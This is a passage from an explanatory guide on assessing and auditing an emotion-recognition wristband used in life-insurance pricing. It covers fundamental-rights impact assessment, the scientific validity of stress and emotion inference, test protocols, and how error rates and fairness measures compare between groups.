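The insurer now has to decide which of these harms matter most. Mantelero (2026) offers a method for this in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which the European Commission's research department issued in May 2026. He wrote it for scientists applying for EU research money, and it is not official EU guidance, according to a notice at the front. Rijo (2026) points out in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that Mantelero's web sources date from early 2024 and that he doesn't mention the 2026 amendment. Insurers can still use the method because Mantelero aligned it with the AI Act and lists life and health insurance pricing among his examples.

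The assessor takes each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the system could affect and rates four things: how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to undo. Mantelero had already tested the approach with the Catalan data protection authority. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, define the levels as follows:

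| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Unlikely | May happen | Probable | Highly probable |
| Exposure | Few of the people identified | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Gravity | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious or even irreversible |
| Effort to undo | Easy, such as correcting a record | Some difficulty, such as extra cost or stress | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health | Impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

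Assessors combine probability and exposure to rate the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort to rate its severity. They then combine likelihood and severity into an overall level for the right being assessed. A colour-coded grid gives the result of each combination. Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels partly because assessors tend to pick the middle of a scale, and a scale of four has no middle. They use no numbers and never combine the ratings for different rights into one rating for the system.

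For the wristband, suppose that 400 of the 40,000 wearers have an anxiety disorder or a heart condition that keeps their scores high. Four rows of the assessment might look like this:

| Right | Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The insurer links a band to the wrong policy, and the customer has to get the record corrected | Low | Low | Low |
| Consumer protection | A customer overlooks the clause on renewals and has to cancel when she notices it | Low | Low | Low |
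| Private life | The insurer learns from the yearly average that a customer is going through a bad time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Customers with an anxiety disorder or heart condition score above 80 and lose their cover | Very high | Very high | Very high |

In the last row, the harm is highly probable and would affect nearly all of the 400, so its likelihood is very high. A customer who loses her cover may struggle to replace it, because other insurers may ask about past refusals. If she then dies uninsured, her family loses the payout and nobody can restore it. Both parts of the severity rating are therefore also very high.

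If the insurer converted the levels into numbers from 1 to 4 and averaged them, it would get 2, or "medium", and would tell its board that the scheme carried a moderate risk. Mantelero and colleagues reject averaging on legal grounds, because a small effect on one right can't compensate for a large effect on another. For example, tidy record-keeping doesn't compensate a customer for losing her cover. The arithmetic is also doubtful, since nothing shows that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to very high.

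Rating all wearers together in a single row can hide the same harm. The 400 are only 1% of all 40,000 wearers, so measuring exposure against the total lowers the rating from very high to low. Mantelero and colleagues tell assessors to measure exposure among the people a system could affect, not the whole population, but an insurer could still argue that the system could affect every wearer. The insurer should rate the smaller group separately.

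Other methods use numbers. FRIAct, described in MediaLaws (2025), calculates a score for each right from the severity and probability of harm. The rights remain separate, so the refusals would stand out there too. Numbers may also help a developer compare two versions of a system. Canada's tool combines answers from different areas into a single score, an approach that Mantelero criticises. The tool also deducts 15% from the risk score if a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation. A system that scores 55% then falls below the 50% line, from Level III to Level II, even if none of the safeguards addresses its worst harm.

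### Measures, decision and review

The insurer should first choose measures for the row rated very high. It could exempt customers who send a doctor's letter, but they would have to reveal a diagnosis, which would raise the rating for private life. It could stop refusing renewals and use the scores only to give discounts. The harm would then be much less severe, though customers with these conditions would still pay more than others for the same cover. Or it could keep the scores out of pricing altogether, which would remove the harm.

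After choosing its measures, the insurer rates every right again and keeps both sets of ratings so a regulator can see what changed. Planned measures shouldn't count yet. The EDPB classes safeguards as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and uses the last label only for those shown to work in live use.

An assessor weighs the rights against one another only after rating them. In one of the Catalan cases, the assessors accepted some effect on students' privacy because a learning platform served the students' right to education. The insurer would find such an argument harder to make, because more accurate pricing mainly serves its own commercial interest.

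Someone with authority, such as the chief executive, then has to approve the DPIA and decide whether to proceed. That person must be free to refuse. ENNHRI wants the main purpose of a FRIA to be preventing violations of rights, and an assessment will prevent few violations if it can only end in approval.

If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the insurer to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. Under the AI Act, the insurer sends its completed FRIA questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for a reply before starting.

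The insurer must update the FRIA when anything described in it changes, such as the pricing rule or the people who wear the band. It should also check whether the FRIA is still accurate after each of the maker's software updates. In similar cases, Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but an assessment that the maker wrote for people who use the band to relax would give the insurer little information about the effects of refusing people cover.

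According to Mantelero and colleagues, experienced people in the Catalan project could finish a first round of the assessment in two or three meetings of three hours each. That estimate comes from the people who developed the method, and participants had a specialist to review their drafts, so an insurer working alone should probably allow more time. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) adds that the team should combine knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management.

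### Budapest Bank

An assessment can identify the right risk and still fail, as Budapest Bank's did. The bank's software searched recorded customer service calls for keywords, estimated the speakers' emotions and ranked the calls. Employees used the ranking to decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back first. The bank said it wanted to check the quality of calls, prevent complaints, keep its customers and make its staff more efficient.

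The bank had carried out a DPIA and recognised in it that the analysis was high-risk and could be used to profile and score people. But according to the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, the bank offered no real solutions to those risks. The bank also relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires an organisation to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. In its written balancing test, the bank established only that it needed the analysis for its own purposes. It didn't properly consider whether the analysis was proportionate or how it affected customers' rights.

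Callers had little chance to raise these points themselves. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and the prevention of complaints but gave no meaningful information about the voice analysis. During the investigation, the bank acknowledged that it had not properly informed callers or let them object, because it had concluded that it could not do so.

In February 2022 NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints (about €700,000 at the time), the largest fine it had imposed until then. The bank had to stop analysing emotions, inform callers properly about any other voice analysis, and let them object to it. It also had to limit its analysis of employees' voices to what was necessary, and tell employees how it evaluated them and what consequences the evaluation had. In NAIH's view, only freely given and informed consent could justify analysing the emotions in callers' voices.

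The bank identified the risk but went ahead without adequate measures to address it. An insurer that rated the risk of discrimination "very high" and then took no action would be in the same position. The regulator would also see from the assessment that the insurer had known about the risk.

### How organisations assess rights in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that organisations often don't get as far as Budapest Bank did. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also held a few focus groups and interviews with members of the public whose rights were at stake. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.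 They mostly examined data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. People who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so the interviewees weren't breaking them. The study also left out insurance, and interviews of this kind can't show how common the problem is across the EU. The result is still striking, because since 2018 the GDPR has required DPIAs to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. In the 2026 guidance, which Rijo quotes, Mantelero likewise writes that DPIAs in practice give limited attention to rights other than data protection, and that using data protection categories to judge other rights obscures the reasoning.

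The 2026 amendment therefore looks riskier than a simple cut in paperwork. If the insurer's DPIA barely covers discrimination, a FRIA made up of extracts from it will barely cover it either. The official questionnaire could prevent this by including separate questions about each right. In 2025 the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for the questionnaire, was still developing it with FRA's help.

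Better questions may not be enough, because the organisation with the most to gain from a system also answers them. The Spanish consumer federation CECU makes this criticism in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), which describes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that deployers will be tempted to reduce the assessment to a checklist.

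### Who decides what counts as an impact

An insurer that answers every question carefully still chooses what to measure. Metcalf and colleagues raised this objection in a 2021 paper on algorithmic impact assessments, arguing that assessors construct "impacts" as measurable substitutes for the harms people experience. An organisation may define impacts to suit what it can measure and manage, so its assessment can look thorough without recording the harm itself.

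The insurer, for instance, might measure distress by the number of complaints per thousand wearers, since it already collects that figure. But a customer who cancels her life insurance because she can't bear the constant measurement may never complain, and the insurer would then record her only as an ordinary cancellation.

Metcalf and colleagues don't call for an end to assessments, but they want affected communities and a wider range of experts to help choose how to describe harm, because nobody can assess harm without making that choice. Assessing each right separately also limits the insurer's freedom in describing harm. The Charter includes discrimination, so the insurer can't leave it out just because it has no figures on it. Mantelero and colleagues want assessors to judge the gravity of a harm by the case law on fundamental rights, which is harder to manipulate than a company's own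 opinion.

This answers only part of the objection. The insurer still decides which harms to list under each right and which group to count, and the choice of group alone can change exposure from "very high" to "low". It should therefore record the groups and measures it considered and rejected, with its reasons, so that an auditor or regulator can challenge its choices.

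## Testing whether the signal supports the inference

The insurer's impact assessment examined what would happen to customers if their stress scores affected their cover, but not whether the scores measure stress. An auditor should establish that before comparing how the band treats men and women, or young and old customers, because a useless instrument can pass a fairness test. If the maker replaced its model with a random number generator, the scores would be wrong equally often for every group, and the insurer would be turning customers away at random.

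Testing for fairness first can also lead to the wrong fix. Suppose an auditor finds more errors among older wearers, and the maker responds by recording thousands of hours of data from older people. That helps if the training data included too few of them. But if pulse and sweat don't contain enough information to recognise stress, the new recordings won't reduce the errors.

### Construct validity

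Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but can't observe directly, such as intelligence or stress. A measurement has construct validity to the degree that it measures the intended construct.

The wristband's inference depends on a chain of claims: its electrodes measure sweat, sweat rises with arousal, arousal indicates stress, and stress predicts early death. Each claim needs its own evidence. A maker that shows the band's pulse readings match a hospital monitor's still needs evidence that the band can detect stress.

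*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out conditions that a facial movement must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it. People must usually make the movement when they feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity). Both results must also hold for other people in other situations.

The same conditions apply to sweat. It is a reliable signal of stress if every wearer sweats under stress, but it isn't specific if wearers also sweat when they climb stairs. The insurer then can't tell from a high reading whether the wearer was stressed or climbing stairs. Companies tend to demonstrate reliability because they only have to put people under stress and show that the score goes up.

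### Where the labels come from

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, and its developers usually test it against more labels of the same kind. An advertised accuracy of 95% therefore means 95% agreement with the labels. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers often call such agreement "accuracy" when it shows only that people's judgements match.

Some developers collect training data by asking people to look angry, photographing them and labeling the pictures "anger". A model trained on these pictures learns what people believe anger looks like. Barrett and colleagues compared two studies of posed faces, which together covered students from seven countries, with research on the faces people make during emotional events. The posed faces matched the textbook expressions more closely, sometimes by a wide margin.

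Even skilled actors portray the same emotion in different ways. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

Other developers show pictures or recordings to raters and use their guesses as labels. Katirai (2023) reviews 43 articles in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* and reports the objection that the emotion someone feels, the one they express and the one an observer perceives can all differ. Raters' labels record only the perceived emotion. In an example from *Context Reconsidered*, a close-up of a woman's face takes on a different emotional meaning once the viewer learns that she is Serena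 Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

Having several raters doesn't solve the problem, because they may share the same habits of interpretation. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Western researchers call it fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania.

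In the laboratory stress tasks used to label wristband data, the experimenter knows exactly when the task began but not what the participant felt. Timed arithmetic may frighten one person and amuse another, yet both recordings are labeled "stressed". Public speaking also changes people's breathing, so a model may learn to detect talking instead of stress.

Researchers don't agree on what such tasks induce. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) gathered experiments on emotion for *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* Some of the experiments used the label "stress" for procedures that other researchers consistently labeled anger, such as a social evaluation with harassment, and the team counted these as anger. A developer could use recordings from one of these procedures to build either a stress detector or an anger detector.

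Asking people how they feel has weaknesses too. Katirai lists question wording, faulty memory and people's mistakes about what has aroused them. But if the claim is that a wearer feels stressed, her own report is the closest evidence available. Barrett and colleagues argue that every test of emotion relies on human judgement somewhere, so no label is purely objective and an auditor has to decide whose judgement suits the claim.

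The worst choice of ground truth is the model's own output. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, the patent study that Awumey and colleagues cite, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) found that many applications treated the system's estimates as ground truth. Most also avoided describing their training data in detail. Patent applicants have commercial reasons to stay vague, so their products may be better documented than their applications. Still, an auditor needs to know how a maker labelled its data to interpret the system's accuracy figures.

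### Faces

The scientific dispute about emotion recognition is mostly about faces. Barrett and colleagues call it the common view that each basic emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger, a pout for sadness and a smile for happiness. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, which tested whether people made the expected expression when something provoked an emotion. On average, the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. The strength of the expression correlated only modestly with the measure of emotion, at 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

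People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else. Most of the studies didn't report how often people scowl without being angry, so that rate is largely unknown. Barrett and colleagues do give examples of other expressions that appear without the emotion they are supposed to signal. The "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is known as the sign of real happiness, but people can produce it when they aren't happy. It is also sometimes missing when one would expect it. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled this way, all of them while interacting with other people. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners did.

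Better cameras and software would help programs detect facial movements, which is the first step in interpreting them, but even perfect detection of a scowl would not show why the person was scowling. In a 2017 contest, the accuracy of automated detection was over 90% under ideal conditions but fell below 83% on everyday images. Newer programs may do much better.

Multimodal models, which combine the face with voice, posture or information about the situation, are a more promising answer, since the main objection to face reading is that it ignores context. But if developers train these models on raters' guesses, the models will learn to reproduce those guesses, even with the extra inputs. Katirai also reports a warning that collecting so much context would make surveillance more invasive.

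### Pulse and sweat

The wristband's inference depends on whether different emotions produce different patterns in the heart and skin. Siegel and colleagues analysed about 200 laboratory studies that induced an emotion in healthy adults and measured how their bodies changed from a resting baseline. The table gives the average changes in the two signals the wristband uses. Changes are in standard deviations, so 0.50 means a rise of half the usual spread in readings.

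| Induced state | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance responses rose by similar amounts in all five emotions, including happiness. Heart rate rose in four of them. The figures for disgust and the neutral state are too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Results varied widely between studies of the same emotion, especially anger and fear.

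Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort results into the six states, since a pattern across several signals might reveal more than any one of them. It was right 31.5% of the time. A program that ignored the bodily signals and always answered "anger" would have been right about 31% of the time, because anger made up 76 of the 247 entries when the researchers counted their studies by state. This comparison is rough, because the classifier worked with a slightly different set of 241 cases. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time if the six states were equally common, but they weren't, so that figure is a less suitable baseline.

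Defenders of bodily "fingerprints" can reply that the emotions people feel in laboratories may be too weak to produce a clear pattern. The classifier also had a hard task, since more than half of the measurements were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. And some individual experiments have distinguished emotions. But Siegel and colleagues note that two of them found patterns that didn't match, even though they used the same music and films. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a high score on one laboratory dataset.

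Barrett co-wrote both this review and the one on faces, and she is a leading advocate of the theory that emotions have no fixed bodily signatures, so readers may discount her interpretation. But even if her interpretation is wrong, an insurer who sees only a rise in skin conductance can't tell whether the wearer is frightened or delighted.

### The Garmin study

Siegel and colleagues left out most experiments labelled simply "stress", and none of the studies they included followed people through daily life. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the insurer's case. The researchers gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch to wear for 85 days. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. Four times a day, the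 students received a prompt on their phones to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared each answer with the watch's average score in the surrounding half hour. For the 730 students with enough data, each one-point rise in felt stress was associated with a rise of about half a point in the watch's score. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would therefore correspond to a rise of about 3 points out of 100, while a typical student's score varied by about 22 points overall. For many students, the estimated relationship was reversed, with the score falling as they felt more stressed.

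Time of day predicted the watch's scores far better than the students' answers about their feelings did. Scores were lowest in the morning. The answers alone explained 0.1% of the variation in the scores, while a model that also used the time of day explained 13%.

The insurer needs to compare one customer with another, and the scores were no better for this purpose. Students who felt more stressed than others over the whole period had slightly higher average scores, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

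One possible explanation is that the watch measures arousal well but mislabels it as stress. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) quotes Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, on what a fast heartbeat could mean: "you could be afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused." Another possible explanation is that a single question is a crude measure of stress. The students also reported little stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so the watch had few extreme cases to detect.

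Careless answers seem a less likely explanation, because the same students' reports of how well they had slept agreed robustly with the hours of sleep the watch recorded. The link between reported tiredness and the watch's "body battery" was weak, but stronger than the link for stress.

The insurer's wristband may still work, since it measures skin conductance as well as pulse, and its maker may have a better model. But the maker can no longer assume that a popular type of product works and leave the insurer to prove otherwise.

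### A test protocol for the wristband

An auditor could test the wristband in eight steps. Before she sees any data, she should write down how she will analyze it and which results would count as failure.

1. **State the claim exactly.** "Measures stress" is too vague to be wrong. A testable version would be: "Customers whose yearly average is above 80 feel stressed more often than other customers of the same age and health." It names the people, the period and the threshold that the insurer uses.

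2. **Choose ground truth that fits the claim.** For felt stress, the auditor can ask wearers several times a day. If the maker claims to detect a bodily stress response, she needs hormone samples or laboratory equipment. A claim about early death requires records of deaths, which a six-week trial can't supply.

3. **Check the signal.** Volunteers wear the band together with a chest monitor and laboratory electrodes, at rest and while moving. The auditor records how much data the software discards, and whose. In the Garmin study, the typical student's stress data had gaps amounting to 42% of the possible values, partly because the watch gave no score during exercise.

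4. **Test agreement with independent measures.** The score should rise when a wearer feels more stressed than usual, and people who are more stressed than others should score higher. Fixing the analysis in advance matters here. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching the watch's data to the students' answers, and the largest estimate was about four times the smallest. They reported them all, but a maker could publish only the best one.

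5. **Try other causes.** The same volunteers climb stairs, drink coffee, sit in a hot room and watch the end of a close football match. Some should wear the band through a cold. If these raise the score as much as a stressful task does, the band can't single out stress.

6. **Repeat the measurement.** A volunteer wears one band on each wrist for a day. Her state is the same for both, so any difference is error. If the two scores are often 15 points apart, the auditor should check whether averaging over a year removes the error or whether one band always reads higher. In the second case, a customer could lose her cover because of the unit she happened to receive.

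7. **Leave the laboratory.** The auditor repeats the comparison for several weeks in ordinary life, with people who resemble the insurer's customers and whose data the maker never used in training. Steps 3 to 6 can't replace this one, because a laboratory contains few of the things that make a pulse race at home.

8. **Compare the model with a trivial baseline.** The auditor checks how well someone could guess the wearer's stress without the sensor, from the time of day or from her usual answer. The band has to beat that guess by enough to justify measuring her body.

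The fifth and sixth steps are cheap and need no access to the model, so it makes sense to try them early. A clear failure there can make a long field study unnecessary.

### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Auditors can also test a system when nobody knows the correct answers, by changing something irrelevant to the inference and checking whether the output changes. If it does, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong.

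In 2021 reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested software from the Munich company Retorio that estimated job applicants' personalities from short videos. They had an actress give the same answers with different accessories, and her personality profile changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so some of the change might have come from her voice or face. The reporters therefore also edited only the background of her video, and found that adding a bookshelf changed the profile too.

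The company replied that appearance and surroundings also influence human interviewers. That is true, but it undermines the reason for buying the software, since neither an interviewer nor software can learn from the furniture whether an applicant is conscientious.

In 2022 Rhea and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic audit of two personality predictors, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both products used text such as résumés and social media profiles, not biometric data, but the same method can be applied to biometric systems. When the auditors gave Crystal the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, it often produced different scores. They found substantial instability in both products and concluded that neither could be considered a valid test. Because the products failed on their makers' own assumptions, the auditors didn't have to decide what personality is or whether it predicts success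 at work.

An auditor could test the wristband by replaying one recording through two versions of the software, pairing the same band with a different phone, or cutting the first ten seconds from a day of data. The score should barely change. Passing these tests does little to prove that the band measures stress, because a band that consistently scored the effects of coffee as stress would pass them all.

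### Where the inference holds up

Some inferences from the body work well. Siepe and colleagues cite research in which wearables captured much the same information about arousal as laboratory equipment, with some limitations, and their own results for sleep were good. Sleep and pulse are narrower concepts than stress and can be checked against accepted instruments. A driver-monitoring company that claims only to detect closed eyes can defend its claim far more easily than one that claims to detect anger.

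Personal baselines can also help. A resting pulse of 75 may be high for one wearer and normal for another, so it makes sense to compare each wearer with her own past readings. *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent* supports this approach, since it implies that a model fitted to one person could find a pattern that a general model would miss. But comparing people with themselves is not enough, as Siepe and colleagues did so and still found almost no link between the watch's score and the stress wearers felt.

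A personal baseline also suits some uses better than others. A wearer could use it to see that today is unusual for her. But the insurer wants to know which customers are more stressed than the rest, and a customer who has been under strain for years would have a high baseline, so her score would look normal.

The case for using a weak signal is strongest where mistakes do little harm, such as in an app that only suggests breathing exercises. A weak signal may also be enough for research on averages, such as whether one film scene excites audiences more than another, because random errors partly cancel out across hundreds of viewers. That averaging doesn't help when an insurer uses the signal to decide whether to renew one customer's policy.

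### Results that should stop a deployment

No single accuracy figure can separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, because the evidence a system needs depends on what its user does with the output. Some results should still stop the insurer from using the score on any customer's cover:

- Exercise, heat or excitement raises the score as much as stress does.
- The score predicts felt stress no better than a guess made without the sensor.
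- The same person falls on both sides of the threshold when only the band, the phone or the software version changes.
- The maker won't say what the score measures or how it labelled its training data, so nobody can carry out the test.

The first result is the hardest to fix. More training data won't help if two states produce the same sensor readings, though an additional sensor might. If the maker sold the score as a measure of arousal instead, the insurer would need to test whether arousal predicts early death.

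The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, goes further and thinks all emotion recognition should be banned, citing a 2022 warning from the UK's data protection regulator. The evidence on faces and physiology supports a narrower rule for audits, under which the maker should have to show that its own product works for the use it is selling, and the insurer should treat the score as unproven until then.

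## Measuring errors and comparing them between groups

Even if the wristband passes those tests and responds to stress more than to stairs or coffee, it will still make mistakes. The auditor needs to know how many it makes, of what kind, and whether it makes more of them for some groups of customers than for others. The examples below assume that she knows who was really stressed.

### Five measures from one set of results

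The auditor tests the band on two groups of 1,000 wearers each, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. In each group, 100 people are truly stressed. The band flags anyone whose score is above the insurer's threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed and flagged (true positives) | 80 | 60 |
| Stressed but not flagged (misses) | 20 | 40 |
| Not stressed but flagged (false positives) | 90 | 110 |
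| Not stressed and not flagged (true negatives) | 810 | 790 |

She can calculate five measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | True positives ÷ all stressed people | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all unstressed people | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 110 ÷ 900 = 12% |
| Precision | True positives ÷ all flagged people | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 60 ÷ 170 = 35% |
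| Selection rate | All flagged people ÷ everyone tested | 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17% | 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The band flags the same share of people in both groups, giving an impact ratio of 1.0, but its error rates differ. It misses twice as many stressed people in group B, and only 35% of its flags there are correct, compared with 47% in group A. The selection rates are still equal because group B has 20 fewer correct flags and 20 more false ones.

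The impact ratio is popular partly because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who is stressed. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software relies on it. Overall accuracy isn't a much better guide. The band classifies 89% of group A and 85% of group B correctly, but a band that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time.

Which measure matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. In this example the insurer refuses to renew their policies, so the false positives do the harm, with 90 unstressed people in group A and 110 in group B losing their life insurance. A stressed customer whom the band misses keeps her cover. If the insurer offered counselling instead, the misses would be harmful because stressed customers would go without help.

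The impact ratio can also change a lot depending on whether the auditor counts refusals or renewals. If the insurer refuses to renew cover for 5% of one group and 10% of another, the ratio of the refusal rates is 0.5, but the ratio of the renewal rates is 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An insurer that reported only the renewal ratio would be above that threshold even though one group lost its cover twice as often as the other.

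### Spies, stress and base rates

The base rate, which is the share of people who really have the condition, is 10% in group A. The band wrongly flags only 10% of the unstressed people in this group, yet more than half of the people it flags are not stressed. Unstressed people outnumber stressed people nine to one, so even a small share of them can outnumber the stressed people the band correctly flags.

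Among government employees, the base rate of spying is far lower. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether federal agencies should screen their staff with polygraphs. It worked through a hypothetical case of 10,000 employees who include 10 spies, with the test set at two different thresholds:

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
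|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

At the first threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. At the second, eight of the ten spies would pass the polygraph. The test would still classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

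These figures overstate how well the polygraph works, because the council assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. It concluded that agencies shouldn't rely on polygraphs to screen employees, and that any agency that did should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and the insurer doesn't have one either, since no laboratory can establish how stressed a customer was last year.

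The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For group A, precision is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 47%. If the maker tests the same band in a laboratory where half of the volunteers are under stress, sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision rises to 89%. An auditor who reads "89% of alerts are correct" in a brochure should therefore ask what share of the people tested were stressed.

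Base rates can also differ between groups. Imagine a group C in which 300 of the 1,000 wearers are stressed, perhaps because many of them look after sick relatives. The band has the same sensitivity (80%) and false positive rate (10%) for them as for group A. It flags 240 stressed people and 70 others, so precision is 77% and the selection rate is 31%. Group A's selection rate is 0.55 times as high, so the auditor would find a large disparity in the impact ratio even though the error rates are equal.

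The maker can't remove this conflict by tuning the band. If base rates differ between two groups but sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same, the formula implies that precision must differ too, unless the band raises no false alarms. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this problem in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in a debate about software that predicts reoffending. The auditor therefore has to decide which measure should be equal, and why, before she sees the results. For an insurer that refuses cover, the false positive rate seems the best choice, because it is the risk that the band will cause someone without the condition to lose her policy.

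### How much of the gap could be luck

The auditor tested a sample of wearers, and a different sample would have given slightly different figures. The 95% margin of error on a sensitivity of *p*, measured on *n* stressed people, is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The table gives the margins for the two groups with 100 stressed people in each and with 20 in each.

| Stressed people tested in each group | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Gap, in percentage points |
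|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% ± 8 | 60% ± 10 | 20 ± 12 |
| 20 | 80% ± 18 | 60% ± 21 | 20 ± 28 |

With 100 stressed people in each group, luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. With 20, the true gap could be zero, or the band could even work better for group B. (The approximation is rough for samples this small, but a more exact method wouldn't settle the matter either.)

Only stressed people count towards *n*. At a base rate of 10%, the auditor must recruit about 200 wearers from a group to find 20 who are stressed, and about 1,000 to find 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many wearers.

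The false positive rates are less conclusive, even though each is based on 900 people. The gap is 2.2 points with a margin of error of 2.9, so it could be due to chance. The auditor should report that the band misses more stressed people in group B, and that she doesn't yet know whether it also raises more false alarms there. She should not call the false positive rates "the same", because her data are also consistent with a gap of five points.

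### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Once the auditor has found a real gap, she needs to find its source, because the remedy depends on it. One possible source is a sensor that is less accurate for some people. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so the readings can be less accurate for people with darker skin.

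In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with the oxygen level in arterial blood drawn at about the same time. In their main sample, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which a doctor might find reassuring, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A 2022 study by Fawzy and colleagues found that inaccurate readings were associated with delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients with COVID-19 qualified for treatment.

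Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* quotes researchers who date the first reports of pulse oximeters' uneven accuracy across skin tones to nearly 40 years ago. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but it didn't require them to. Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University later searched the FDA's published summaries of approved devices for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review, only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Even a summary that mentions skin colour may not show that the device works equally well for everyone.

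The FDA proposed stricter recommendations for pulse oximeters in January 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers would test at least 150 people across three skin-tone groups. The FDA wants them to assess skin tone both by eye, on a ten-shade chart, and with an objective measurement, and to state on the label if a device performs comparably across groups. Makers of oximeters already on sale could submit their data for a 30-day review, and Undark (2025) adds that the agency proposed publishing a list of reviewed devices. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) was still a draft in April 2026, and even the final version will be non-binding.

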